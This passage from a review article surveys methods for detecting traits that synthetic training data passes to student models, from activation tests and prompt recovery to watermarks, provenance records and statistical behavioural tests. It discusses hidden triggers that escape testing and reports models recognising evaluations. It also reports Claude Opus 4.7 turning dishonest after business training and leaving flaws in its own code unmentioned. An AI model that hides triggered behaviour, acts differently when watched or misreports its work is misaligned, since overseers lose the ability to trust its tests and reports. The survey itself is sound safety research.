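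Even the good predictions may partly reflect hindsight. The right value of α depends on the model and the subject, and Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the truth, a developer with a new dataset cannot choose α this way. If it means the highest rate, the method is biased towards predicting a rise. The value of α makes a large difference. With four examples from the Reagan dataset, the predicted rate was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model's answers became repetitive nonsense.

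Four examples were enough to show the trend because every example in the dataset came from a biased source. Wang and colleagues expect mixtures of biased and ordinary data to be harder and left them to future work.

Their evidence on safety is weaker. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of hostile prompts. After training on harmless instructions that did not discuss safety, the rate rose to 44.85%, while the method had predicted 52.10%. Adding random numbers to the activations lowered the rate, so the predicted rise does not seem to come simply from damage to the model. But for a similar dataset that did discuss safety, subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate to as much as 48.00%, and adding it raised the rate to 47.25%. If a push in either direction makes the model less safe, we can infer little about the data from the size of the rise.

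It is also unclear how much of what this method detects is non-semantic. A model's activations reflect a text's meaning as well as its other patterns. Wang and colleagues also modelled their datasets partly on those of Draganov and colleagues, in which others later found readable traces of the preference. In a cleaner test with numbers, Hadley and Gultepe recorded the original model's average activations on 512 answers from a teacher steered to prefer an animal and on 512 from a neutral teacher. The difference between the two averages was unrelated to the animal, and adding it to the model had no coherent effect on the model's preferences.

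Gradients worked better than activations. The gradient measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's ability to predict the teacher's numbers. Gradients may work better because activations mostly reflect what a text contains, and a list of digits has the same content whichever model wrote it. The gradient depends on where the model's own predictions differ from the teacher's choices, and the trait should show up in those differences.

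In Gemma 2B, the average gradient over a steered teacher's data aligned with the vector that Hadley and Gultepe had used to steer that teacher. Adding the gradient to the model's activations moderately shifted its preferences towards the target animal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the alignment was weaker, and adding the gradient had no coherent effect. With data from prompted teachers, the gradients showed nothing useful in either model.

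Hadley and Gultepe also had the correct vectors to compare the gradients with. When they translated the gradients into the tokens those gradients would promote most, no animal words came up. They point out that a developer without a list of candidate vectors would probably not have recognised the trait.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

The gradient test fails for prompted teachers, but a developer can try to reconstruct the prompt instead. SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for the system prompt that would make the model, before it is trained on the dataset, most likely to write that dataset.

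A short argument explains why that prompt should be the teacher's own. Suppose the teacher used system prompt s* to write answers y to requests x. Now put some other prompt s in front of the same model and measure how badly it predicts those answers:

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

This error has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers, which is the same for every s. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities under s are from those under s*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the probabilities are identical, so no prompt can have a lower error than the teacher's.

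Suppose the teacher's next digit is 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. A prompt that produces the same probabilities has an error of 0.673. A prompt that makes the two digits equally likely has an error of 0.693, and one that overshoots to 0.8 and 0.2 has an error of 0.778. The differences are small for one digit, but they add up over 10,000 sequences.

The researchers show that two different prompts almost never produce the same probabilities, under mild assumptions about how the model got its weights. Their proof also assumes unlimited, unfiltered data. Real datasets are finite and filtered, so the theorem gives a reason to look for the prompt but does not guarantee finding it.

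The search is hard because there are too many possible prompts to try, and a program cannot change a word by a tiny amount to see whether the error falls. SALVE instead uses a soft prompt. Because a model processes tokens as lists of numbers, it can also accept lists that match no token. The researchers put 128 such lists where the system prompt would go, freeze the model's weights, and use gradient descent to adjust the lists until the model predicts the dataset well.

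Nobody can read a soft prompt directly, so the researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often puts the soft prompt into words, but it sometimes gives only a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant. A beam search, which extends several candidates at once and keeps the best, makes the translation more reliable. The model first generates 64 opening sentences. A program tries each one as the system prompt, measures the error on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest error. The model then generates 16 continuations of each, and the program scores them in the same way. After 12 rounds, SALVE returns the prompt with the lowest error from any round.

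The researchers ran SALVE five times on each of four number datasets, written by Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Given the recovered prompts, the model named the target animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% under the teachers' real prompts and 5% under Qwen's default prompt.

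LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words, named the animal in 17 of 20 runs. Seven methods that search for text in other ways never named it. Some of them found gibberish strings that predicted the numbers almost as well as SALVE's prompts. SALVE's success therefore depends heavily on the model's ability to describe its own soft prompt, an ability researchers do not yet understand well.

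SALVE also worked when the data was somewhat diluted. The researchers replaced part of each dataset with random numbers or numbers from an unbiased teacher. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same mixtures at which a trained student began to prefer it.

The search did much worse when the teachers got their preference from a steering vector. Across three models and nine animals, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36 runs, the search found such a prompt but chose a different one that fitted the data better. A prompt may be too crude to describe what the vector does.

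SALVE and the gradient test have opposite strengths, so a developer who does not know how a teacher got its trait would want to run both. The weak result for steered teachers matters more in practice than the strong one for prompted teachers. An unwanted trait in a commercial teacher probably comes from its training, not from a prompt telling it to love something. Steered teachers are closer to this case because the researchers learned the steering vectors from example answers.

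### Unintended lessons in preference data

The researchers also tried SALVE on the subsets of preference data that make models flatter users or become misaligned, running it three times on each of five models. They gave each recovered prompt to a second language model, which predicted five ways training might change behaviour. A judge then checked whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three prompts scored highly over 10 repetitions of this test. Prompts recovered from random subsets of the same data nearly always scored close to zero.

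These prompts were less tidy than the ones recovered from numbers. One combined a promise to give only compliments with a warning about being very judgmental about carbs. A developer would have to decide which parts to take seriously, and a trait weaker than the dataset's main effects might not appear.

The subsets in that test had known effects. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for unplanned effects in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusals or bold type.

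Their reasoning starts from what preference training does. In the standard theory, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 1, an answer whose reward is one point higher becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other. Training therefore favours any feature that is more common in the preferred answers, whether or not the dataset's makers wanted it.

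Bhalla and colleagues compared the features in each preferred answer with those in the rejected one, grouped related features, and ranked the groups by how much they differed. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured how much each group changed in the model's own answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. The lower figure is unsurprising, since many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

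The comparison showed that some pairs in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after training the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. Other pairs rewarded flattery in answers about physics, or links in answers on sensitive topics. Almost all the links the trained model produced were invented. Bhalla and colleagues had not planted any of these problems, so these findings are better evidence about ordinary training data than the animal experiments are.

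Removing the problems was harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger set of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training, and they suggest that other, related preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had.

The R² figures are less general than they look, because the predictions and the outcomes both come from the same autoencoder's features and the prompts used to measure the changes came from Dolci. The method also relies on features that a person can interpret, and a preference carried by digits might not activate any of them. Hadley and Gultepe's failure to find the trait in activations is some evidence that it wouldn't.

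### Forecasts that do not need the weights

Someone who fine-tunes a commercial model through its developer's service cannot see the model's activations or gradients. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of training without access to either. Their study covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and resisting shutdown. They ran fine-tuning for many of the possible pairs of model and dataset.

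A forecaster had to give the probability that training would make a particular failure more common. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's drift after training on harmless questions and answers. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option.

Their own forecaster begins with a language model that samples 100–200 of a dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second model reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression, a simple formula with learned weights, then turns four numbers into a probability:

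- the score for the failure in question
- the highest score for any failure
- how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs
- how often the untrained model already shows it

Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on new datasets and on five models more capable than any it had learned from. Its AUROC was 0.801, meaning it ranks a case in which a failure emerged above one in which it did not about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Frontier models given 100 rows and asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Their scores rose when they were also given the same data's effects on weaker models, but stayed below 0.8.

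Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may reflect weaker general ability rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Either way, their forecasts could not replace measuring how they responded to the dataset.

Part of the forecaster's score reflects how common each failure is, and a version that did not read the data still scored 0.736. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know which one is more likely to cause a given failure. On that question, the forecaster scored 0.700 without reading the data and 0.800 after reading it, so reading the data helps, at least when the problem is in its content.

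The forecaster's only information about the student is its failure rate before training, which has a small weight in the formula, so two students get nearly the same forecast for the same dataset. Yet some effects, such as subliminal learning, depend on the particular combination of model and dataset. In the training runs, such combinations accounted for as much as 40% of the variation in outcomes, although this figure includes noise.

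The benchmark does not test for it either. In the datasets that target a failure, a safety monitor had not flagged any of the examples, but a model had confirmed that each one contained an identifiable instance of the failure. Number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for owls would presumably contain nothing for the model that writes the report to describe.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. They gave the forecasts to a classifier that chose which rows to remove from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a public dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the data filtered this way added the least misalignment in all four models tested, though an ordinary classifier tied with it in one. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of rows at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the misalignment score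 rose by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering and by 0.13 with no filtering, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Cost, access and false alarms

The methods differ in what a developer must have and must already suspect.

| Method | Cost | Access to the student | Trait known in advance? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 10–27% of fine-tuning time | Activations | Yes, to choose test questions | None reported on ordinary data |
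| Gradients | Not reported | Weights | Yes, as a vector | Not measured |
| SALVE | 1.5 GPU-hours per run | Weights | No | Rare on random preference data |
| Feature comparison | Not reported; needs a sparse autoencoder | Activations | No | Not measured |
| Forecasting | Queries to other models, after more than 150 training runs to fit the formula | Answers to test questions | Yes, from a list of 16 failures | Probably common |

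Wang and colleagues' method most clearly saves time. With Gemma 3 12B and the panda data, a prediction took 708 seconds on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took 7,371 seconds. SALVE may save no time on a small dataset. It took 1.5 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model twice that size in 28–42 minutes on the same type of processor, though with different data. SALVE's advantage is that it describes the trait in words, so the developer does not have to guess it first.

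Wang and colleagues' method can find only the changes a developer asks about. A developer could ask about hundreds of possible traits, but each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. Their results contain no false alarms partly because they ignored changes in preference below a threshold, which they set differently for different models and tasks. A developer checking a new kind of trait would have to find a suitable threshold, probably by training some student models.

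Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can depend on what the developer plans to do with the dataset. Suppose SALVE identifies the animal in data that barely changes Llama students under standard training. A developer who will train that way does not need the warning, but it is useful to one who plans to publish the dataset, because others may train differently.

On a test set in which half of the cases were real failures, the forecaster classified 69.7% correctly. A rough estimate for the full test set, where 22% of cases are real failures, assumes that it recognises both kinds of case equally well. Out of 1,000 cases, it would then flag about 153 of the 220 real failures and 236 of the 780 harmless cases, so about six in ten flagged cases would be harmless. Of the 611 cases it passed, 67 would be failures, which is a risk of 11% instead of 22%. This could help a developer decide which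 datasets to examine first, but would not justify training on the rest without further tests.

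## Checking where the data came from

A developer who cannot predict a dataset's effect from the data may still know which model wrote it. In the owl experiment, the numbers look ordinary, but a note that the teacher's system prompt told it to love owls would have been enough to warn anyone who read it. Gisler and colleagues, whose paraphrases got past a strict judge, suggest that tracking provenance and evaluating the teacher may still work where filtering fails, though they tested neither.

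A useful provenance record includes the teacher and its exact version, the base model it started from, and the system prompt used to generate the text. It also lists later steps, such as translating, rephrasing and filtering the text and selecting the final examples. Selection belongs in the record because it can create an effect by itself. In the experiments with subsets of preference data, no teacher had the trait, and the researchers produced it just by choosing which pairs to keep.

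The record should also cover models that wrote none of the text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that when a teacher model only scored a student model's answers, a mark hidden in the scores still showed up in the form of the student's answers and in how the student solved problems.

### Rejecting data and changing teachers

The simplest use of a record of where data came from is to reject data from a suspect teacher model. If a teacher turns out to be misaligned, a developer who has recorded the source of every row can remove everything that teacher generated, including rows that passed every content filter. But someone has to discover the misalignment first, and by then the developer may have trained several models on the data.

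A developer can also choose a teacher from a different model family. This is a sensible precaution against signals that depend on shared weights, although some preferences have crossed between families in ordinary text and in selected preference data. The developer needs to know the teacher's base model, because a model's name can mislead. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B but made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model, so it would share starting weights with a student built on the same Qwen base.

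### Auditing the teacher

One advantage of testing the teacher rather than its data is that a single audit can cover every dataset the teacher writes. Another is that the trait is often easier to see in the teacher than in its students. A model told to love an animal names it in nearly every answer, while its students have named it in anywhere from almost none of their answers to nearly all of them.

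The audit has to use the system prompt that the teacher had when it generated the data, since without that prompt the owl-loving teacher is an ordinary model. The audit also finds only the traits it tests for. The teacher in Dubiński and colleagues' work that answered in French when a question contained a female name would pass any audit whose questions contained no female names.

An audit may find the teacher's trait without showing what the student will learn. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, another trait usually increased more in the student than the teacher's trait did. A teacher with no unwanted trait can also write data with harmful side effects, so an audit that found no such trait would not have ruled out the problem with Claude Opus 4.7's business-skills data.

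### Missing records and signed ones

Many models come with no documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 44.2% of the models in that study had a model card, the standard page describing a model. A card doesn't have to name the teacher models that generated the training data, so the share of models with a usable record of their synthetic data is presumably lower.

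Where a record exists, a cryptographic signature lets a reader check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was accurate to begin with. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes one signed record already in use. When Claude produces a supported type of file, such as a PNG or JPG image, it attaches a signed note in C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. The note records only that Claude made or processed the file. A developer deciding whether to train on the file would also want to know the model version, the prompt and any later edits.

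### Watermarks in text

For text, Anthropic uses a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words that someone with a secret key can detect. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, explain a closely related method. A language model gives each possible next token a probability p and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, the key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the token with the highest value of

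R^(1/p)

Suppose "coffee" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "tea" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7. The values are 0.31 for "coffee" and 0.41 for "tea", so the model writes "tea". The key gives different numbers after other words, and on average the model still picks each token as often as its probability implies. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people saw no difference in quality between text with and without the watermark.

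The key holder checks a text by recalculating R for every token and adding up −ln(1 − R). Ordinary text scores about 1 per token, and watermarked text scores more because the method favours tokens with a high R. An ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would score above 1,100 only about once in 1,000 cases.

A watermark is a non-semantic signal that nobody can find by reading the text. The company that added it can detect it because it knows exactly what to look for, but nobody has that knowledge when a model accidentally passes on a trait such as a preference for owls.

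Anthropic explains that its watermark can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or only edited it heavily. A text without the mark could come from a person or from another company's model. The mark is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, where the model has little choice about what to write, and a complete rewrite removes it. It also carries no information about the conversation that produced the text, so it could not show whether a Claude model had been told to love owls.

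### Watermarks that reach the student

A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark. A developer may therefore be able to check whether a teacher model learned from another company's model by testing it for such traces.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. They feed the answers to a separate small model and compute the gradient, the direction in which training on those answers would push that model's weights. They do the same with text that the teacher wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions that unrelated models have in common, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. If the suspect has never learned from the marked text, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

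The researchers fine-tuned 1,200 student models with 24 architectures on a watermarked teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test identified 79% of the student models when the watermark depended on a window of one token and 45% when the window was three tokens. An earlier method identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The result depends heavily on how the student was trained and questioned. The table gives detection rates for the three-token watermark at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a detection rate of about 1% is no better than chance.

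| Condition | Students identified |
|---|---:|
| All 24 architectures | 65% |
| 10% or less of the training text watermarked | About 1% |
| 75% of the training text watermarked | Over 90% |
| LoRA rank 16 | 16% |
| LoRA rank 512 | 100% |
| Later reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 93% |
| Later fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% |
| Questions about code instead of mathematics | 4% |

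A positive result is therefore strong evidence, but a negative one means little. A different test still found the mark in 95% of students after the fine-tuning on general reasoning, but it required access to the students' weights and the original training text.

A missing watermark also does not rule out that a trait has passed. The watermark was easiest to detect at high LoRA ranks, while Feng and colleagues found that simple animal preferences passed most strongly at low ranks. The two studies used different data and training, but a developer cannot assume that a student picks up both signals together.

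### Testing whether one model descends from another

Other tests need no watermark. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives two models the same random prompts and compares their outputs. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their outputs should agree more often than would be expected by chance or from unrelated models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models with several possible ancestors. It produces a list that should contain all the true relatives at a chosen confidence level. This guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the amount of test data grows.

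*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendants, so similar behaviour does not always mean that one model descends from another. The paper's test instead relies on models' tendency to memorise training text.

Tests that examine a model's internals can be very accurate. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by the internal patterns associated with refusing requests. In one test, the method matched all 76 modified models to the right base family, and independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01. All 76 came from the six candidate families, but a developer investigating an unknown teacher may not have its ancestor among the candidates.

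*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that most methods based on internal activations need access to the model's internals and may struggle to distinguish closely related models with similar architectures. The second limitation matters here because Tang and colleagues found that traits passed much more readily between copies of one model than between models that differed only in their initial weights, so a developer may need to tell such models apart.

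People can also abuse these tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) discusses earlier work in which conventional fingerprints proved vulnerable to false claims of ownership. A match is therefore less reliable if the party that supplied the fingerprint may be dishonest.

Most of these methods look for inherited weights. A student distilled from another company's model is trained on that model's text instead, so detecting it requires a different test. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained two groups of comparison models, one on a teacher's written reasoning and one only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. With a Qwen teacher and small Llama suspects, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of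 2%. This was one small study, and training comparison models for a leading commercial system would cost far more.

### What disclosure rules require

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form for the summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data that they made or had made for them. If the models that generated the data are general-purpose models on the market, the developer must name them and link to their summaries where available. For other models, including the developer's own unreleased ones, the developer need only provide "information", including a general description of the models' training data if this is known and needed to protect people's legal rights.

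If the student is a modified version of a general-purpose model already on the EU market, its developer must name that model in a separate field. Together, these fields could show whether a student and a named teacher share a base model.

The form leaves out much of what a safety check would need. Developers do not have to report system prompts, the filters applied to synthetic data (apart from measures against illegal content) or the share of data from each teacher. They report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest being everything above 10 trillion tokens. Public datasets go in another part of the form, where developers have to name only those that make up more than 3% of the public data of the same type. A developer could therefore use a small public dataset from an unknown teacher without naming either.

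The synthetic-data section also excludes the use of models to "clean or enrich data". The Commission's examples are text descriptions of images and similar metadata. A developer could perhaps argue either that this exclusion covers rephrased web text or that it doesn't.

These gaps exist partly because the Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, while protecting trade secrets. It mentions distillation as something users and companies may want to know about for competition reasons, rather than as a safety concern.

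The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty took effect. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check individual works in the training data.

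Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to assess, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Three of the five scored 100% for transparency on the synthetic-data section, while Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60% and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 8.89%. Microsoft had not labelled its document as an EU summary, so it may not have meant to follow the form. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published their summaries later in 2026.

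The AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to machine-readable marking in all Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. About 190 organisations have signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act. If the marks work and the companies that hold the keys let developers check for them, developers should find it easier to identify synthetic text in a web crawl.

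### A disputed lineage

Even a model's maker and its accusers may disagree about which models it learned from. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make its new model, Kimi K3.

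*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims. A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 shaped most of Kimi K3's training, but they do not rule out a short round of fine-tuning at the end or the use of earlier Claude models.

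On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory lists 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used. The agencies acknowledge that distillation also has legitimate uses. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing had made its own accusation in July.

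Some evidence comes from the models' writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether leading models could identify who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 to Claude, although it was fairly good at recognising earlier Kimi models. This fits the accusation of distillation, but Kimi K3 could also have picked up Claude's style from Claude-written text on the web. Fable 5.2 also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, an American model, to OpenAI's GPT. Either distillation is common well beyond the accused companies, or a similar style is weak evidence of it. Anthropic's watermark cannot settle the question, because Claude models began to carry it only after Kimi K3 came out.

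A developer who uses Kimi K3 as a teacher can therefore record its name correctly and still not know which models it learned from. This may not matter much for signals that depend on shared weights, since training on Claude's text would not give Kimi K3 Claude's starting weights. It matters more for traits carried by the meaning of the text, such as flattery or a political slant. Kimi K3 could have learned these from Claude's answers and could pass them on in its own.

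The dispute may also make records less reliable. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory describes resellers who strip identifying information from requests to American models, so a buyer of the resulting text may be unable to confirm which model wrote it. The agencies also suggest that AI companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then have text that the teacher model's owner had deliberately changed, even though the record correctly named the teacher.

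## Testing the student after training

A developer who cannot rely on the record of a dataset's origin can still train the student and test its behaviour. This measures the behaviour the developer cares about rather than the text that might cause it. But the developer learns whether the data was fit to use only after training, and the test detects only behaviour that its questions elicit.

### Comparing a student with a control student

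A behavioural check starts with a written description of the behaviour and a set of questions likely to bring it out. The developer trains the student and a control student, then asks both the same questions many times under the same system prompt. A program or a model judge counts the answers that show the behaviour, ideally with no labels showing which student produced them. The developer then compares the two students' rates.

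The control keeps the developer from blaming the dataset for an effect of fine-tuning itself, such as the one that nearly stopped Wang and colleagues' model from naming New York City.

Egan and colleagues used control students to check whether animal preferences passed through their new kinds of data. Each control student learned from the same model as the others, but that model was given a neutral system prompt. The researchers asked each student 50 questions about animals, 100 times each, for a total of 5,000 answers, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

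A control student is harder to make outside the laboratory. Egan and colleagues could remove the teacher's trait by changing its prompt, but a developer worried about an unknown trait in a commercial teacher has no version of that teacher known to lack it. The developer could train the control student on text from another model, but that text would also differ in style and quality, so a difference between the two students would be harder to interpret.

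Some behaviours also come in degrees. Ye and colleagues had a judge score each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and averaged the scores. This picks up mild cases that a yes-or-no count would miss, but it can be hard to tell from the average how serious the individual cases were. An average of 0.1 could come from one answer in ten scoring 1 or from half the answers scoring 0.2, with the rest scoring 0.

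### How many answers a test needs

Rare behaviours take many answers to detect. Suppose a developer wants to detect whether a dataset raises the rate of some harmful answer from 1% to 3%. The developer first chooses a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when the two rates are equal, and a power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Common choices are 5% for the significance level and 80% for the power.

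If each model gives n answers and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the gap between the measured rates varies by chance with a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

At the 5% level, the measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as a real difference. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.842 standard errors larger still, or 2.802 in all. Solving for n gives

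n = 2.802² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 3% and 1%, the bracket is 0.0291 + 0.0099 = 0.039 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so each model has to give about 765 answers. On average, 23 of the student's answers and 8 of the control's would then show the behaviour. With 100 answers each, the expected counts would be 3 and 1, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The number changes a lot with what the developer wants to show.

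| Aim of the test | Answers per model |
|---|---:|
| Tell 30% from 10% | 59 |
| Tell 3% from 1% | 765 |
| Tell 3% from 1% for each of 20 behaviours | 1,460 |
| Tell 2% from 1% | 2,300 |
| Show that a 2% rate has risen by less than one point | 2,400 |

The figure for 20 behaviours is higher because each additional test raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If training changed nothing and the tests were independent, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A standard correction is to test each behaviour at the 0.25% level. The developer then needs 1,460 answers for each behaviour.

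The test in the last row comes closest to a certificate. If both models have a true rate of 2% for the behaviour, it gives the developer an 80% chance of ruling out a one-percentage-point rise with 95% confidence. It requires about three times as many answers as detecting a rise from 1% to 3%.

These calculations treat every answer as independent, but a model that brings up owls once in reply to a question will probably do so again if asked the same question. If the choice of question accounts for a tenth of the variation in a model's answers, 5,000 answers to 50 questions carry about as much information about questions of that kind as one answer to each of 459 questions. When both students answer the same questions, some of this variation cancels out, but the developer would still learn more from asking new questions than from repeating old ones.

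The calculations also compare two particular models, and a second student trained on the same data may behave differently. Ye and colleagues found that some side effects did not reappear when they repeated the training. Collecting more answers from one student does not reveal differences between training runs, so Egan and colleagues were right to train with several seeds. For a large model, the extra training runs may cost more than all the questioning.

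### Behaviours that need an untested context

The sample-size formula works only if the test includes the situations in which the student misbehaves. Suppose a student and its control both give harmful answers 1% of the time, but the student's rate rises to 50% when a question contains a certain trigger. If 1 in 1,000 test questions contains the trigger, the student's overall rate is 1.049%. Distinguishing that from the control's 1% would take about 660,000 answers per model.

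If no test question contains the trigger, both models have a rate of exactly 1%. The gap in the formula is then zero, so no value of n is large enough. The chance of a positive result stays at 5%, the false-alarm rate, however many answers the developer collects.

The triggering context can be one that nobody would suspect. For example, one student named wolves in half its answers under a particular system prompt, but rarely did so under an empty prompt. A developer can vary the prompt, language, subject, conversation length and available tools. But 20 options for each of these five features give 3.2 million combinations, and the trigger may depend on a feature the developer didn't vary.

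Every test is also a context of its own, because the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous behaviour. When the institute asked the model to tell records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks, the model was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In one test of whether it would sabotage safety research, the model mentioned without prompting in 26.3% of cases that it might be in a test. The institute saw no spontaneous sabotage but advised caution about the results, partly for this reason.

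Anthropic made a similar comparison using 89 real sessions in which its own staff had worked with the model. Opus 4.8 readily recognised fully simulated test sessions as less realistic, but had more trouble with tests that continued a real session in a working copy of the software environment. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. This is reassuring, but only about the representations that Anthropic knew how to suppress.

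### The business-skills training in Claude Opus 4.7

Developers have rarely reported tracing bad behaviour in a released model to part of its training, but Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.7. It had trained the model in business skills and in holding its own against adversarial AI agents. It found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of Opus 4.8.

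The difference was visible in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model manages a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not show the misaligned behaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown. It also did worse in business because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic is now working on training that would restore the skills without the dishonesty.

Anthropic explains the discovery only briefly. It writes that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment, but in its account of the decision it does not describe the test that exposed the problem or give the size of the effect. It also does not say there whether it trained a comparison model without the business material, or whether people or a model wrote that material.

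Ye and colleagues call the material a dataset and say the discovery came after the model's release. Anthropic refers only to "training". A training environment is usually a simulated task in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. If that is what Anthropic used, there may have been no finished text to screen, and the model may have learned to be dishonest because dishonesty raised its scores. The case is therefore good evidence that training in one subject can make a model less honest, but weak evidence about synthetic data.

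In its launch announcement for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour than for Opus 4.7. The new model was also about a quarter as likely to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. The announcement did not mention the dropped business training. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in many other ways, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from dropping that training.

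### Auditing a model for hidden behaviours

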